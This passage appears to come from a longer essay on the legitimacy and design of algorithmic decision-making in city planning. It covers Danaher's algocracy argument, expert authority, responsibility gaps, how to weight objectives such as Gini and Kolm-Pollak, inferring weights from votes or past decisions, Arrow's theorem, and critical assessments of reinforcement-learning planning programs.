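Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information people work with and so limit how they can take part. Officials may still sign every order. He argues as follows:

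1. A legitimate way of making decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces their scope for doing either.
3. Therefore growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. People traditionally shelved books with books and films with films. Amazon's program instead assigns each item to any shelf with space and records the location by barcode. The purpose is easy to understand, and the warehouse is apparently far more efficient, but workers cannot find anything without the program's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions will also drift from systems people can follow to systems they can't. Trade secrets and secrecy laws hide some systems, machine learning produces rules that programmers often cannot explain, and each new program interacts with older ones.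 He thinks people should be able to examine and dispute the factors behind a decision, and not only know the system's general purpose, though they don't need to understand every line of code.

One reply is to require human review. Danaher answers that reviewers cannot assess what they cannot interpret. Even if a system were interpretable, he argues, most residents would not understand it and would have to trust specialists, whose rule he also considers a threat to legitimacy. Some people object that we already defer to experts. He responds that this is a compromise we should probably give up if we could, and that data mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

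For city planning, the case for review is stronger than Danaher allows. People write the fire program's objective and constraints, so anyone can read what it is meant to achieve. There are only 9,880 ways to choose three stations from forty, so the program can score every one. A residents' group that prefers a different three can score its own plan with the same formula and see where it falls short. Checking a plan this way takes far less skill than finding one. A reinforcement learning system is harder to review, because residents can read the score that guided its training but can't see why it made a particular choice.

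If Danaher's test required every resident to understand the models used, central banks would fail it too. They pass a weaker test, because rival economists and journalists can criticize the reasons they publish. Passing that weaker test should be enough for a machine as well. A council that adopted the fire program on the terms above would pass it, provided that councillors and outside critics could understand the reasons. Danaher notes that many researchers call a system interpretable if properly trained colleagues can interpret it, but he considers that insufficient for politics.

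A related objection concerns publicity. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a just society must treat its members as equals and must also let them see that it does, because people disagree about justice and tend to misjudge each other's interests. If he is right, a public decision needs reasons that connect it to the law and the facts, and the people affected need access to those reasons. Machine learning often seems to fail both requirements, because it classifies by statistical similarity and its workings are hard to inspect. For example, it would be wrong to fine a driver because people with her model of sports car are often caught speeding, even if she had been speeding.

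The sports car example also shows why this objection is weaker against policy design. The fine is wrong because it ignores what the driver herself did. But a plan for fire stations has to use statistics about districts, since nobody knows whose house will burn next. Statistical reasons are appropriate for such a plan, so the only remaining problem is access to them.

Some critics would accept an opaque system if the city publicly gave its reasons for introducing it and if people, not machines, heard the appeals. This may concede too much, because a resident who asked why her station closed would learn why the council trusted the program, but not why the program chose her station. An expert agency that gives reasons for each decision does better. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* describes the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that people must be able to know about governing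 power and challenge it, and that opaque systems could make this impossible.

Better technology could largely solve the problems of algocracy and publicity. Even today, a city can refuse contracts that keep the formula secret and choose a method people can understand, though such methods are sometimes less accurate. But several objections would still apply to a machine that everyone could understand.

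### Reasons that everyone could accept

John Rawls did much to develop the idea of public reason, which holds that people may impose rules on one another only for reasons that every reasonable person could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Any program that ranks policies rests on assumptions that people can reasonably reject. Some are about evidence, such as whether old fire records predict future fires well enough. Others are about values, such as whether to spend five times as much to save a life in a remote district as in a crowded one. A high score from the program is therefore not enough to justify a plan to the people who lose from it.

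Officials' plans rest on disputed assumptions too. The council can at least compare a formula's weights with principles that nearly everyone accepts, and reject any formula that gives more weight to wealthy residents' lives. But shared principles, like Boston's agreed aims, don't settle the trade-offs. Justifying a plan becomes a formality if the city's standards always prevail, but the city could never close a station if any resident's standards were enough to block the plan.

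A council can answer much of this objection in the usual way, by voting on the main weights as well as on buying the program. Similarly, the British government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it.

### Knowing better and having authority

The argument from better results resembles an older argument for rule by experts. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, states the older argument in three premises: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats reply that no such answers exist or that knowledge of them is evenly spread. The philosopher David Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and disputes the third premise instead.

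In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but argues that this doesn't settle who should rule. He calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He holds that authority needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and some reasonable citizens will doubt that economists, for example, should have extra power. Residents could likewise believe every forecast from a fire program with an excellent record and still question its authority to make decisions.

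The economist Bryan Caplan was not persuaded by Estlund's appeal to general acceptability, which he thought came close to a circular defence of democracy. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he replied that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses an article in which the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not have power over others, which is a separate claim from saying that experts should. His argument might be a reason to take decisions about station closures away from a foolish council, but it wouldn't show that the program, or the company that sells it, should make them instead.

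*Authority and Expertise* argues that obeying an expert helps people only if they find it easier to follow her instructions reliably than to work out the answer themselves. People with different outlooks may also have reason to follow different experts, or none. These problems are somewhat smaller for fire programs, because a city can test rival programs on the same past fires. But residents who disagree about what counts as a good result will also disagree about which program passed.

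Estlund's objection doesn't rule out central banks. He allows in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that there can be legitimate bosses, and the Bank of England's powers come from Parliament, which can change them, and not from its economists' skill. A council could lend authority to the fire program in the same way. The objection applies when a fire department quietly starts treating the program's output as final. A more accurate program would not help in that case, because nobody with the right to give it the decision has done so.

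### A judge who could be in your place

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that in a democracy, the people who pass judgement should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgement themselves. A juror knows that she could have been the defendant, and this makes the verdict a form of self-rule. A machine can never stand trial, so on this view it should not judge, even if its verdicts are better by every practical measure. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that this vulnerability makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle.

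A critic can answer that the ability to trade places matters because of what it achieves, and that a machine might achieve the same things by other means. This answer works for benefits such as care and restraint, but less well if the value lies in people ruling themselves, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson believe.

Their main example is the criminal trial, and the argument is weaker outside the courtroom. Many human policymakers are safe from their own decisions, although a councillor who lives near a closed fire station may wait longer for a fire engine. Central bankers seldom lose their jobs when they raise interest rates, and the officials who routed American freeways through minority neighbourhoods mostly didn't have to live beside them. If the city's councillors adopt the program, people who could suffer from its plans have at least approved it. The argument remains strong in individual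 cases, such as whether to evict a family that owes rent, because the person deciding can show mercy.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the program closes a fire station, and a child then dies in a house fire nearby that the station would have covered. People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over its cause. The programmers didn't choose which station to close, the fire chief couldn't have predicted the choice, and punishing a program is pointless, so it seems that nobody is to blame for a decision that led to a child's death. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

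The gap in responsibility is much smaller if the people who chose to rely on the program can be held responsible for that choice. An employer often has to pay for harm that an employee causes at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong, and a city could accept liability for its software on the same basis. Large agencies already need rules like this because dozens of people can contribute to a decision that none of them controls. If the council adopted the program in a public vote, residents can also look up who voted for it.

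Compensation still doesn't give the parents anyone who will explain the decision and take responsibility for it. Some officials may even prefer this, since they can easily tell an angry meeting that "the computer chose it." Better software might prevent some deaths and make errors easier to trace, but the city would still have to name someone to answer for them.

### A city that governs itself

Federico Cugurullo, who studies AI in cities, considers a city's government as a whole. In The Conversation, he warns of the "autonomous city", where AI systems do social and managerial work without people in the loop. His main premise is that autonomy is zero-sum, so people lose it as machines gain it. Because cities are handing decisions to machines, he concludes that residents risk losing their role in city government. He stresses that people are handing over control through political decisions,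 rather than machines seizing it. His example is Neom, a development in Saudi Arabia whose plans include a city that many AI systems would manage.

The zero-sum premise is too strong. A city that automates its traffic lights frees its engineers for other work, and a resident whose bus arrives on time has more control over her day. Handing over a task can be an act of self-government, as when a parliament makes its central bank independent. Neom is also an awkward example, because Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy and residents would probably have had little say under human managers either.

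One version of the argument, about gradual loss, is harder to answer. A council might have good reasons to automate its fire stations, then its bus routes and then its clinic sites, and might keep the legal power to revoke each program. Ten years later, the staff who could draw up a plan by hand have retired. Each program now uses the others' results, so the council cannot switch one off without disrupting the rest. Danaher similarly says that it may be very difficult to insist on human review once opaque systems dominate a field.

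Public votes offer little protection against this dependence, since the council voted for every step. The council would also need staff who could run the service without the program. Cities can come to depend on expert agencies too, but an agency has people who can follow new instructions when the council changes its mind. Better technology would probably make the problem worse, because it is hard to justify paying people to keep up a skill when a program does the job better every year. Paying employees to adjust Boston's bus routes reduces the program's savings, but the district would need those people if it ever had to draw the routes without the program.

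## Choosing what the machine is to maximise

An official who picks a clinic site can say afterwards only that she wanted good access for everyone. A program needs a formula, and whoever writes it has to choose what to measure and how much each measurement counts. These are moral choices because they affect who gains and who loses.

### What the formula measures

Suppose a city wants a housing plan that reduces income inequality. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in income between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of it.

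A row of eight equally populated blocks might have four where everyone has an income of 20 and four where everyone has 60. Two residents picked at random would differ in income by 40 half the time and not at all otherwise, so the average difference is 20. The Gini is that difference divided by twice the average income of 40, which is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25.

This calculation doesn't depend on where the blocks are. The Gini is 0.25 whether rich and poor blocks alternate, so that all seven pairs of neighbouring blocks differ in income, or the poor blocks are all at one end, so that only one pair does. *Note on beneficial AI and urban planning* makes the same point with a map of London. Shuffling the values on the map leaves the Gini unchanged, although in two of the three shuffled versions the high and low values end up in separate areas.

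A machine set only to lower the Gini therefore takes no account of segregation, and it will separate rich from poor if that makes a plan fit the budget. It could also lower the Gini without helping anyone. If everyone in the four poor blocks had to leave the city, all the remaining residents would have an income of 60, and the Gini would fall to 0.

The city could add a second term to the formula that rewards mixed neighbours. But then someone has to say how much mixing would make up for a given rise in the Gini.

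The Gini can also mislead when planners apply it to distances. Suppose one plan puts half the residents two minutes from a clinic and half four minutes away, while another puts everyone ten minutes away. The Gini is about 0.17 for the first plan and 0 for the second, so a machine minimising it would choose the second, which is worse for every resident. *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires a measure of fair access to reflect both how long journeys are and how unequal they are.

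Other things residents care about may be missing from the data altogether. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in Montréal that asked 28 residents what makes a street inclusive. They gave more than 600 descriptions, which the researchers grouped into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve people then rated 120 street photographs, and a model trained on their ratings scored 45,000 more. The model explained 89 per cent of the variation in ratings of photographs held back for testing. But a photograph seldom shows whether people get harassed on a street or how the police treat them there, so the model's scores can closely match the ratings and still be wrong about how inclusive the street is.

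### How much each person counts

People who accept the same measure can still disagree about how to add it up. Suppose a new clinic will serve 9,000 people in area A and 1,000 in area B, and the city has two possible plans.

| | Area A (9,000 people) | Area B (1,000 people) | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 4 minutes | 14 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Plan Y | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 8 minutes |

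A program that minimises the mean journey time will select X, while one that minimises the longest journey will select Y. Choosing Y over X adds two minutes to each A resident's journey, or 18,000 minutes in total, and cuts six minutes from each B resident's, or 6,000 minutes in total. Y therefore has the lower weighted total journey time only if each B resident counts more than three times as much as an A resident. Better travel data would make the figure of three more accurate, but the city couldn't use it to determine whether B's residents should count twice as much as A's or four times as much.

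Philosophers have proposed several rules for this kind of choice. Utilitarians favour the plan that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's equally. If a minute matters the same to everybody, they would choose X. But minutes are only a proxy for welfare. If a 14-minute journey makes many people in B skip appointments, saving them six minutes might do more than three times as much good per minute as saving time elsewhere, and then utilitarians would choose Y. Research on missed appointments could help settle which plan does more good.

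Prioritarians hold that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. They could choose Y even if a minute did the same good in both areas. How much more the benefit matters is a value judgment, so studying appointments can't settle it.

Maximin is the rule of making the worst-off as well off as possible. It selects Y, but it can leave everyone else much worse off. Maximin would select a third plan in which everyone travels 7.9 minutes, even though, compared with Y, the residents of A would each lose almost two minutes and those of B would each save only six seconds.

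Horton and colleagues use a formula, the Kolm-Pollak equally-distributed equivalent, that covers the whole range between the mean and the longest journey. Written for travel times, it is:

score = (1/*k*) × ln(average of *e*^(*k* × *t*))

Here *t* is each person's travel time, and *k* is a positive number that sets how strongly the city objects to inequality. The exponential makes long journeys count disproportionately, and the logarithm turns the result back into minutes. If everyone's travel time were equal to the score, the outcome would be just as good as the actual, unequal times. When *k* is close to zero, the score is close to the mean, and as *k* grows, it approaches the longest journey.

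Planners set *k* by choosing an "inequality aversion" number, which Horton and colleagues say is typically between 0.5 and 2, and scaling it to the distances involved. With an aversion of 1, scaled to plan X, X scores 6.0 minutes and Y scores 6.2, so the program would select X. With an aversion of 2, X scores 7.5 and Y scores 6.3, so the program would select Y. An analyst could therefore get either result with a setting in the typical range.

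The conflict isn't always this sharp. Horton and colleagues tested their method on the largest American cities, including a New York problem with more than 200 million yes-or-no variables. They report that it greatly shortened distances for the worst-off residents while keeping the average distance close to the minimum possible. A city should find out how much these goals conflict in its own plans before it spends months debating how to weight them.

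### Lives, minutes and money

So far everything has been in minutes. A real clinic also costs money and may save lives, and a single formula can include time, money and lives only if someone decides how much each is worth relative to the others.

Governments usually use cost-benefit analysis to measure a project's value. Analysts list the effects of the project compared with not doing it and put a money value on each, often based on what people pay, or say they would pay, to get it or avoid it. They reduce the value of later effects, add up the benefits and divide by the costs. A benefit-cost ratio above one means the measured benefits are larger than the costs.

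A city with a limited budget has to choose between saving lives and spending on other things, though people often object to putting a price on life. If a council rejects a £1 million road crossing that would prevent one death and approves a £3 million crossing that would also prevent one, it could have saved more people with the same money. Putting a value on preventing a death makes this kind of mistake easier to notice.

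This is a good argument for comparing one road crossing with another, but it doesn't show that everything a city provides can be valued on one scale. A council can choose a library over a playground without believing that such a scale exists. Mushkani argues that residents' criteria for streets are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure, because ratings of practicality and aesthetics in Montréal were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). That shows the two criteria are different, but people often trade off unrelated things, such as the price of a flat and its view. The evidence better supports Mushkani's more modest point that a single score contains trade-offs a city should justify in public. Mushkani suggests a "value register", a public record of which criteria the city treats as measurable and which remain in dispute.

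Valuing things by what people would pay also favours those who can pay more. Analysts can correct for this by assuming that an extra pound is worth less to a richer person, but they have to decide how much less. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets this number, the elasticity of marginal utility, at 1.0 for comparing people today with richer people in the future, and also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. If an analyst used these numbers for the eight blocks, a pound in a poor block would count 3 times as much as a pound in a rich one at 1.0, about 4.2 times at 1.3 and about 5.2 times at 1.5.

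The British government now advises against relying on benefit-cost ratios alone. The Green Book is its manual for appraising public spending, and HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that decision-makers still put too much emphasis on these ratios. The Treasury promised to make clear that the manual endorses no arbitrary thresholds and that a ratio below one doesn't automatically mean poor value. According to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* (2026), decision-makers using the new edition should consider effects without a money value, risk, the distribution of gains and losses, and the impact on public finances, alongside the monetised results.

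This is sensible advice for a minister, who can consider all five without giving each a weight. It doesn't work for an optimisation program, which needs either one formula or an instruction to produce several plans for someone to choose from. A city that gives the program only the benefit-cost ratio, because that part is already a number, will repeat the mistake the Treasury was trying to correct.

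### Officials set the weights

The most direct way to get weights is for elected officials to set them. The council could vote to count each resident of B four times as much as each resident of A, and anyone who disagreed would know who was responsible.

Officials may not know how the numbers they choose will affect the results. Boston's school committee, for example, approved its aims for start times before anyone could see how they would affect each school. Some weights are hard even for experts to interpret. One standard siting formula combines the mean journey with the longest, and Horton and colleagues note that its weight has no clear meaning, except that a larger value gives the longest journey more importance.

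It helps to state trade-offs in units that councillors can reasonably argue about, such as metres. Before the 2024 presidential election, advocacy groups used the Kolm-Pollak model to look for early voting sites in a Georgia county. They were willing to use fire stations and churches, but only where this would improve access a lot, because early voting disrupts a building's normal work for days. The model's users can set that threshold as a distance, so that it selects a church only if doing so improves the access score by at least, say, 200 metres.

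Officials also tend to know more than they can put into numbers. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to use such knowledge in the health-post programme that Choo and colleagues' tool was built for. A greedy algorithm first produces a plan that covers as many people as it can. A language model then uses the experts' plain-language advice to change how many posts each district gets, moving at most two at a time. A second greedy search finds sites that largely follow those quotas, and the language model uses the results to adjust the quotas again.

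Two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β, limit how much coverage the plan can lose by following the advice. The search must choose at least a share α of the sites so that each adds at least β times as many people as the best site available at that point would. The final plan then reaches at least 1 − *e*^(−αβ) of the best possible coverage. If both numbers are 1, this is the usual 63 per cent guarantee for a greedy algorithm. With the values in Trabelsi and colleagues' worked example, 0.25 and 0.5, the guarantee is only about 12 per cent.

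These are worst cases, and Trabelsi and colleagues report that coverage stayed high in all three regions they studied. Still, α and β act as weights, because they determine how many people may go without a nearby health post so that the plan can follow the experts' advice. The method also uses a language model to score how well a plan follows the advice. If the model misinterpreted a sentence, it could produce the wrong plan and then score it highly, so the experts would still have to check the sites themselves.

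### People choose from a menu of plans

Officials may find it easier to compare finished plans than to set weights, as they did with school timetables in San Francisco. The machine then has to find the efficient plans, which are those that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. Plans X and Y are both efficient, because each is better for one area.

A menu can also include plans that no weights would produce. Suppose a third site gives travel times of 5 minutes for A and 12 for B. It is efficient too, since neither X nor Y is better for both areas. If B's residents count less than three times as much as A's, X has the lowest weighted sum, and if they count more, Y does. At exactly three times, X and Y tie, and the third site's sum is still higher. A program that minimises a weighted sum would therefore never choose the third site, though the council might well like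 it as a compromise.

The disadvantage is that more goals and more sites can produce thousands of efficient plans, and somebody has to shorten the list. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra et al., 2025) proposes a more principled way to do this for reinforcement learning. It considers a family of welfare formulas, each identified by a single number *p*. These include the utilitarian rule, the egalitarian rule, which counts only the worst-off person's welfare, and the Nash rule, which multiplies people's welfare together. The paper's algorithms search for a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every formula in the family.

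A portfolio like this protects the council against a list that leaves out one side of the moral argument. But two plans can score almost the same under a formula while placing the losses on different neighbourhoods, and the portfolio may include only one of them. Residents of the neighbourhood that loses would want to know that the other plan existed.

Choosing from a menu doesn't avoid weights either. If the council considers only X and Y and picks X, then on a weighted sum it has counted B's residents at most three times as much as A's. The city could publish that figure with the decision, so that people in B could see how the council had valued their journeys.

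### The machine infers weights from past decisions

A machine can also learn what to maximise from decisions people have already made. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and looks for a scoring formula that would explain it, so nobody has to write one. *Note on beneficial AI and urban planning* considers this a promising way to keep people in control, provided the system treats the formula as uncertain and lets a planner stop it.

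*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) applies a related method to PROGRESA, a large anti-poverty programme in Mexico. The programme ranked households, and indigenous households were more likely to get help. This could be because the government gave them extra weight, because they benefited more, or both.

To separate the two explanations, Björkegren and colleagues first used experimental data to estimate how much each kind of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then looked for the weights that, given those gains, best explained the ranking. Indigenous households gained so much more than others that the ranking was consistent with a weight 11.7 per cent lower than that of other households. For example, if one group gains twice as much as another, a government that gives it a weight of 0.6 and the other group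 a weight of 1 will still put it first, because 2 × 0.6 is more than 1.

The ranking also implied a weight 5.7 per cent higher for each extra person in a household and 32.8 per cent lower if the head of the household had finished high school. These weights were similar to the preferences Mexicans stated in a 2021 survey. Björkegren and colleagues also calculated that a government should put richer households first if it cared only about schooling, and favour indigenous households if it cared only about health.

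Inferred weights depend on what the analyst includes. Any outcome left off the list gets a weight of zero, and if officials acted on something the analyst didn't record, such as race, their choices can look like a preference about income. Past decisions reflect limited budgets, bad forecasts and lobbying as well as values. A city that built its last three clinics in rich areas may have valued rich patients more, or it may have owned land there.

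Past decisions may also have been wrong. A system that learned from how American cities routed their freeways in the 1960s might infer that homes in minority neighbourhoods mattered less, and then plan accordingly. Inferring weights is therefore more useful for checking a policy than for making one. Mexico's government could have used the 11.7 per cent figure to ask whether it meant to give indigenous households less weight.

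### The machine learns from votes

A machine could look for the policy that most people would vote for, instead of studying past decisions. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested this with an investment game in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Four players received coins in each of ten rounds and could keep them or put them into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent and went back to the players according to a rule. One player always got 10 coins per round, and the other three got equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each depending on the group.

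It is hard to find a rule under which players are willing to contribute. If the fund is split equally, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so everyone is tempted to let the others contribute. If each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution, they all have a reason to contribute, but the rich player stays far ahead. A third rule pays players according to the share of their coins they contribute, which helps the poorer players but gives the rich one little reason to take part.

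Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier versions of the game. The more a rule paid these virtual players relative to their starting coins, the more likely they were to vote for it. A reinforcement learning system then tested rules on the virtual players and learned to win as many of their votes as possible. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the machine's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

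The machine's rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against the equal split, 60.8 per cent against returning each player's own contribution with growth, and 54.5 per cent against paying by share contributed. Where starting coins were most unequal, it won 47.4 per cent against paying by share contributed, but the difference between the two was not reliable. It also won 62.4 per cent against human referees, who were former players given about an hour's training and paid £2 for each vote they won. The machine's rule was broadly similar to paying by share contributed, but it gave almost nothing back to players who put in less than about half their coins.

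Koster and colleagues say their method relieves researchers of the burden of choosing an objective, but it does so only in part, because they chose to maximise majority support. They acknowledge that a majority can vote to take from a minority, and suggest adding protections to the formula, much as laws protect minorities. They say the results don't support "AI government" and that elected representatives should keep control of carrying out policies.

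In the game, the rich player had some protection because the others needed that player's contributions. Koster and colleagues also trained a version of the machine on virtual players who maximised their own earnings. When starting coins were unequal, this version paid mostly the three poorer players, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. In a vote between the two machine-made rules, 57.2 per cent of people preferred the original. The residents of area A don't depend on those of area B in this way. If everyone voted for the plan that gave them the shorter journey, plan X would win by 9,000 votes to 1,000, and A would lose nothing by ignoring B.

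The players had also tried both rules before they voted, whereas residents can't live with each clinic plan for ten years before choosing one. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar work on auctions and taxes, where people would face the same problem.

Sometimes people have no clear preference for a machine to learn. In a second Montréal project, Mushkani asked residents to compare pairs of computer-generated images of public spaces. One image in each pair came from a model adjusted to match earlier residents' preferences. Residents chose that image in 33.3 per cent of 2,100 comparisons, chose the other in 14.3 per cent and stayed neutral in 52.4 per cent. A city that dropped the neutral answers could report that residents preferred the adjusted model 70 per cent of the time, although they chose its image in only a third of all comparisons.

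### Arrow's theorem

Koster and colleagues asked people to compare two rules at a time. With three or more options, majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three districts of equal size vote on whether to put a clinic in the north, east or south. The first ranks them north, east, south; the second east, south, north; and the third south, north, east. North then beats east by two districts to one, east beats south, and south beats north, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide where the clinic goes.

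The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states his result for a fixed group of people and a fixed set of more than two options. No method of turning everyone's rankings into one collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
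- Social ordering: the result always ranks all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never forms a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on how they rank any third option.

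A city doesn't always need its voting rule to meet every condition in Arrow's theorem. If the possible clinic sites lie along one road and everyone prefers sites closer to home, many combinations of rankings cannot occur, and majority voting never produces a cycle as long as the number of voters is odd. It is therefore too strong to conclude from the theorem, as some people do following the political scientist William Riker, that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

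The theorem also assumes that people submit only rankings, which don't show how strong their preferences are. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A city that adds up minutes of travel avoids his result, because a minute is equally long for everyone, but it still has to make an assumption about how much a minute matters to each person.

If the city makes no such assumption, it loses information it needs. Suppose plan X left the people of B with a journey of 140 minutes instead of 14. Everyone would rank the two plans as before, so any method that used only the rankings would have to choose the same plan.

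## Testing whether the machine's plans are better

Once a city has decided what a program should maximise, it can ask whether the program's plans are better than those its staff would draw up. Researchers have published many such comparisons, and the program's plans usually do better. Before relying on a comparison, a city has to look at how the researchers set it up.

Suppose a program and a fire chief each propose sites for ten stations, and the program's plan scores 20 per cent higher. The difference means little if the program could use any empty square on the map while the chief had to use land the city owns, if the chief had only one afternoon, or if the chief was trying to protect a hospital that the score leaves out. Even with equal constraints and time, a program that has spent two days minimising the average response distance should do well on that measure. Residents want to know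 whether fewer people would die in fires, so the city needs to compare the plans on a measure that the program didn't optimise. It also needs evidence from outside the simulation, which may not account for fire engines that are already out when the next call comes in.

### The Tsinghua community planner

In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing made an early and detailed claim that a machine's plans were better. They trained a program to lay out a neighbourhood of a few square kilometres as a "15-minute city", where residents can reach everyday services within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle.

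A program that plays the board game Go works on a regular grid, but city blocks come in all shapes. Zheng and colleagues therefore turned the map into a graph, a set of points with links between them. Each plot of land, plot boundary, stretch of road and junction is a point, and a link joins any two that touch.

People first decide what the neighbourhood must contain, such as three hospitals and enough homes to fill half the land. The program then places these items one at a time in a fixed order, starting with hospitals and schools because they depend most on good roads. For each item, it selects a link between vacant land and a junction, then uses hand-written rules to cut a suitable plot at that corner. Each new plot adds boundaries and junctions to the graph, which changes the options for the next item. After placing everything, the program turns plot boundaries into roads one by one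 until it reaches a preset number.

A plan can take 100 moves with about 4,000 options at each, so no computer could try every combination. Zheng and colleagues use three neural networks to narrow the search. One rates the places where the next hospital or park could go, and another rates the boundaries that could become roads. The third, the value network, estimates from an unfinished plan how well the finished one will score. The program needs this estimate because it gets no score until the last move of a stage, and from that score alone it would be hard to tell which of a hundred moves had helped. During training, the program becomes more likely to repeat moves that turn out better than the value network predicted. It drew more than a million plans in about two days.

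The land-use score is α × service + ecology, where α is a weight that people set. Service is the share of five needs (education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment) that have a facility within 500 metres of a residential zone in a straight line, averaged over all zones. Ecology is the share of residential land within 300 metres of a park or open space. Roads get a separate traffic score, which is higher for a dense, connected network without dead ends and lower for one with stretches longer than 600 metres or shorter than 100.

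A zone with a school, a clinic, offices and shops nearby but its only cinema 510 metres away has a service figure of 0.8. It would have the same figure if the school were full or a railway line cut off the shops, because the formula counts neither school places nor detours.

### The Beijing tests

Zheng and colleagues tested the program on an invented grid and on two real neighbourhoods in Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen. In the neighbourhoods, they kept the existing roads and homes, treated most of the other land as vacant and used the program to fill it. Its plans scored 0.71 for service and 0.73 for ecology in Huilongguan, and 0.75 and 0.90 in Dahongmen. Plans from a genetic algorithm, an older method that repeatedly mixes and mutates plans and keeps the best, scored 0.43 and 0.59 in Dahongmen.

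Eight professional planners then worked on the same two neighbourhoods with the same starting map and requirements. In Dahongmen, the program's plan was 13.6 per cent better than the best planner's on service and 15.4 per cent better on ecology.

The planners had the same task as the program, which made the test fairer than some later studies. But the plans were scored only on the two measures the program had trained on, so planners got no credit for keeping a school away from a busy road or putting shops where shopkeepers could make a living. The test shows that the program is better than experienced planners at raising these two scores. To learn whether its plans are better for residents, someone would have to score them on something else, such as real walking routes or the number of school places per child.

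In a blind test, Zheng and colleagues showed 100 designers with postgraduate training ten pairs of plans, without saying which plan in each pair came from a person and which from the program. The program's plans won clearly in two of the Huilongguan pairs, with 76 and 85 votes. But in seven of the ten pairs, neither plan got more than 59 votes, which could easily happen by chance. If the program's plans were as much better as the scores suggest, trained designers would probably notice the difference more often. The voters were also all designers, who may care about different things than a parent with a pushchair does.

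In the study's plans for Huilongguan, an average of about 30 per cent of residential blocks were near a given service when there were two facilities of each type, and about 55 per cent when there were four. The program placed the facilities in both cases, but people had decided how many to build. A city could easily gain more by paying for extra clinics than by finding the best places for the ones it has.

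Zheng and colleagues describe the program as an assistant. Once trained, it drew a plan in less than a second, while people took 50 to 100 minutes. In the workflow they propose, designers sketch a concept, such as where to put a shopping centre and a row of offices, the program fills in the layout, and the designers adjust it. People would also have to deal with land ownership, rights of way, segregation and gentrification. Zheng and colleagues ignored hundreds of practical planning rules in most of their experiments, although they say the program can follow them.

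### Later planning programs

Research since 2023 has added language models and more objectives. *Intelli-Planner* (2026), by Yong, Sun and colleagues, assigns uses such as housing, offices or parks to 34 plots in Beijing, 52 in Chicago and 57 in Madrid. A language model takes in data about the area and its residents, sets a target for each land use and recommends uses for each plot. A reinforcement learning program then chooses among the uses, with the recommended ones made more likely to be picked. The total score is the sum of scores for service, ecology, economy, equity and "satisfaction".

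| Total score | Beijing | Chicago | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing layout | 2.51 | 3.20 | 3.21 |
| Random assignment | 2.59 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Best rival method | 3.44 | 4.14 | 3.99 |
| Intelli-Planner | 3.63 | 4.21 | 4.08 |

Yong and colleagues compare the program with a "human planner" and report gains of 45, 32 and 27 per cent. Their human planner is the existing layout, which grew up over decades for other purposes. Assigning land uses at random also beats this layout in all three cities, so beating it is no evidence of skill. In Madrid the random plan scores 0.92 for ecology against 0.37 for the real neighbourhood, probably because two of the eight possible uses are parks and open space, so random assignment turns many business plots into green space. The program's lead over the best rival method is a better guide, and it ranges from under 2 per cent in Chicago to 5.4 per cent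 in Beijing.

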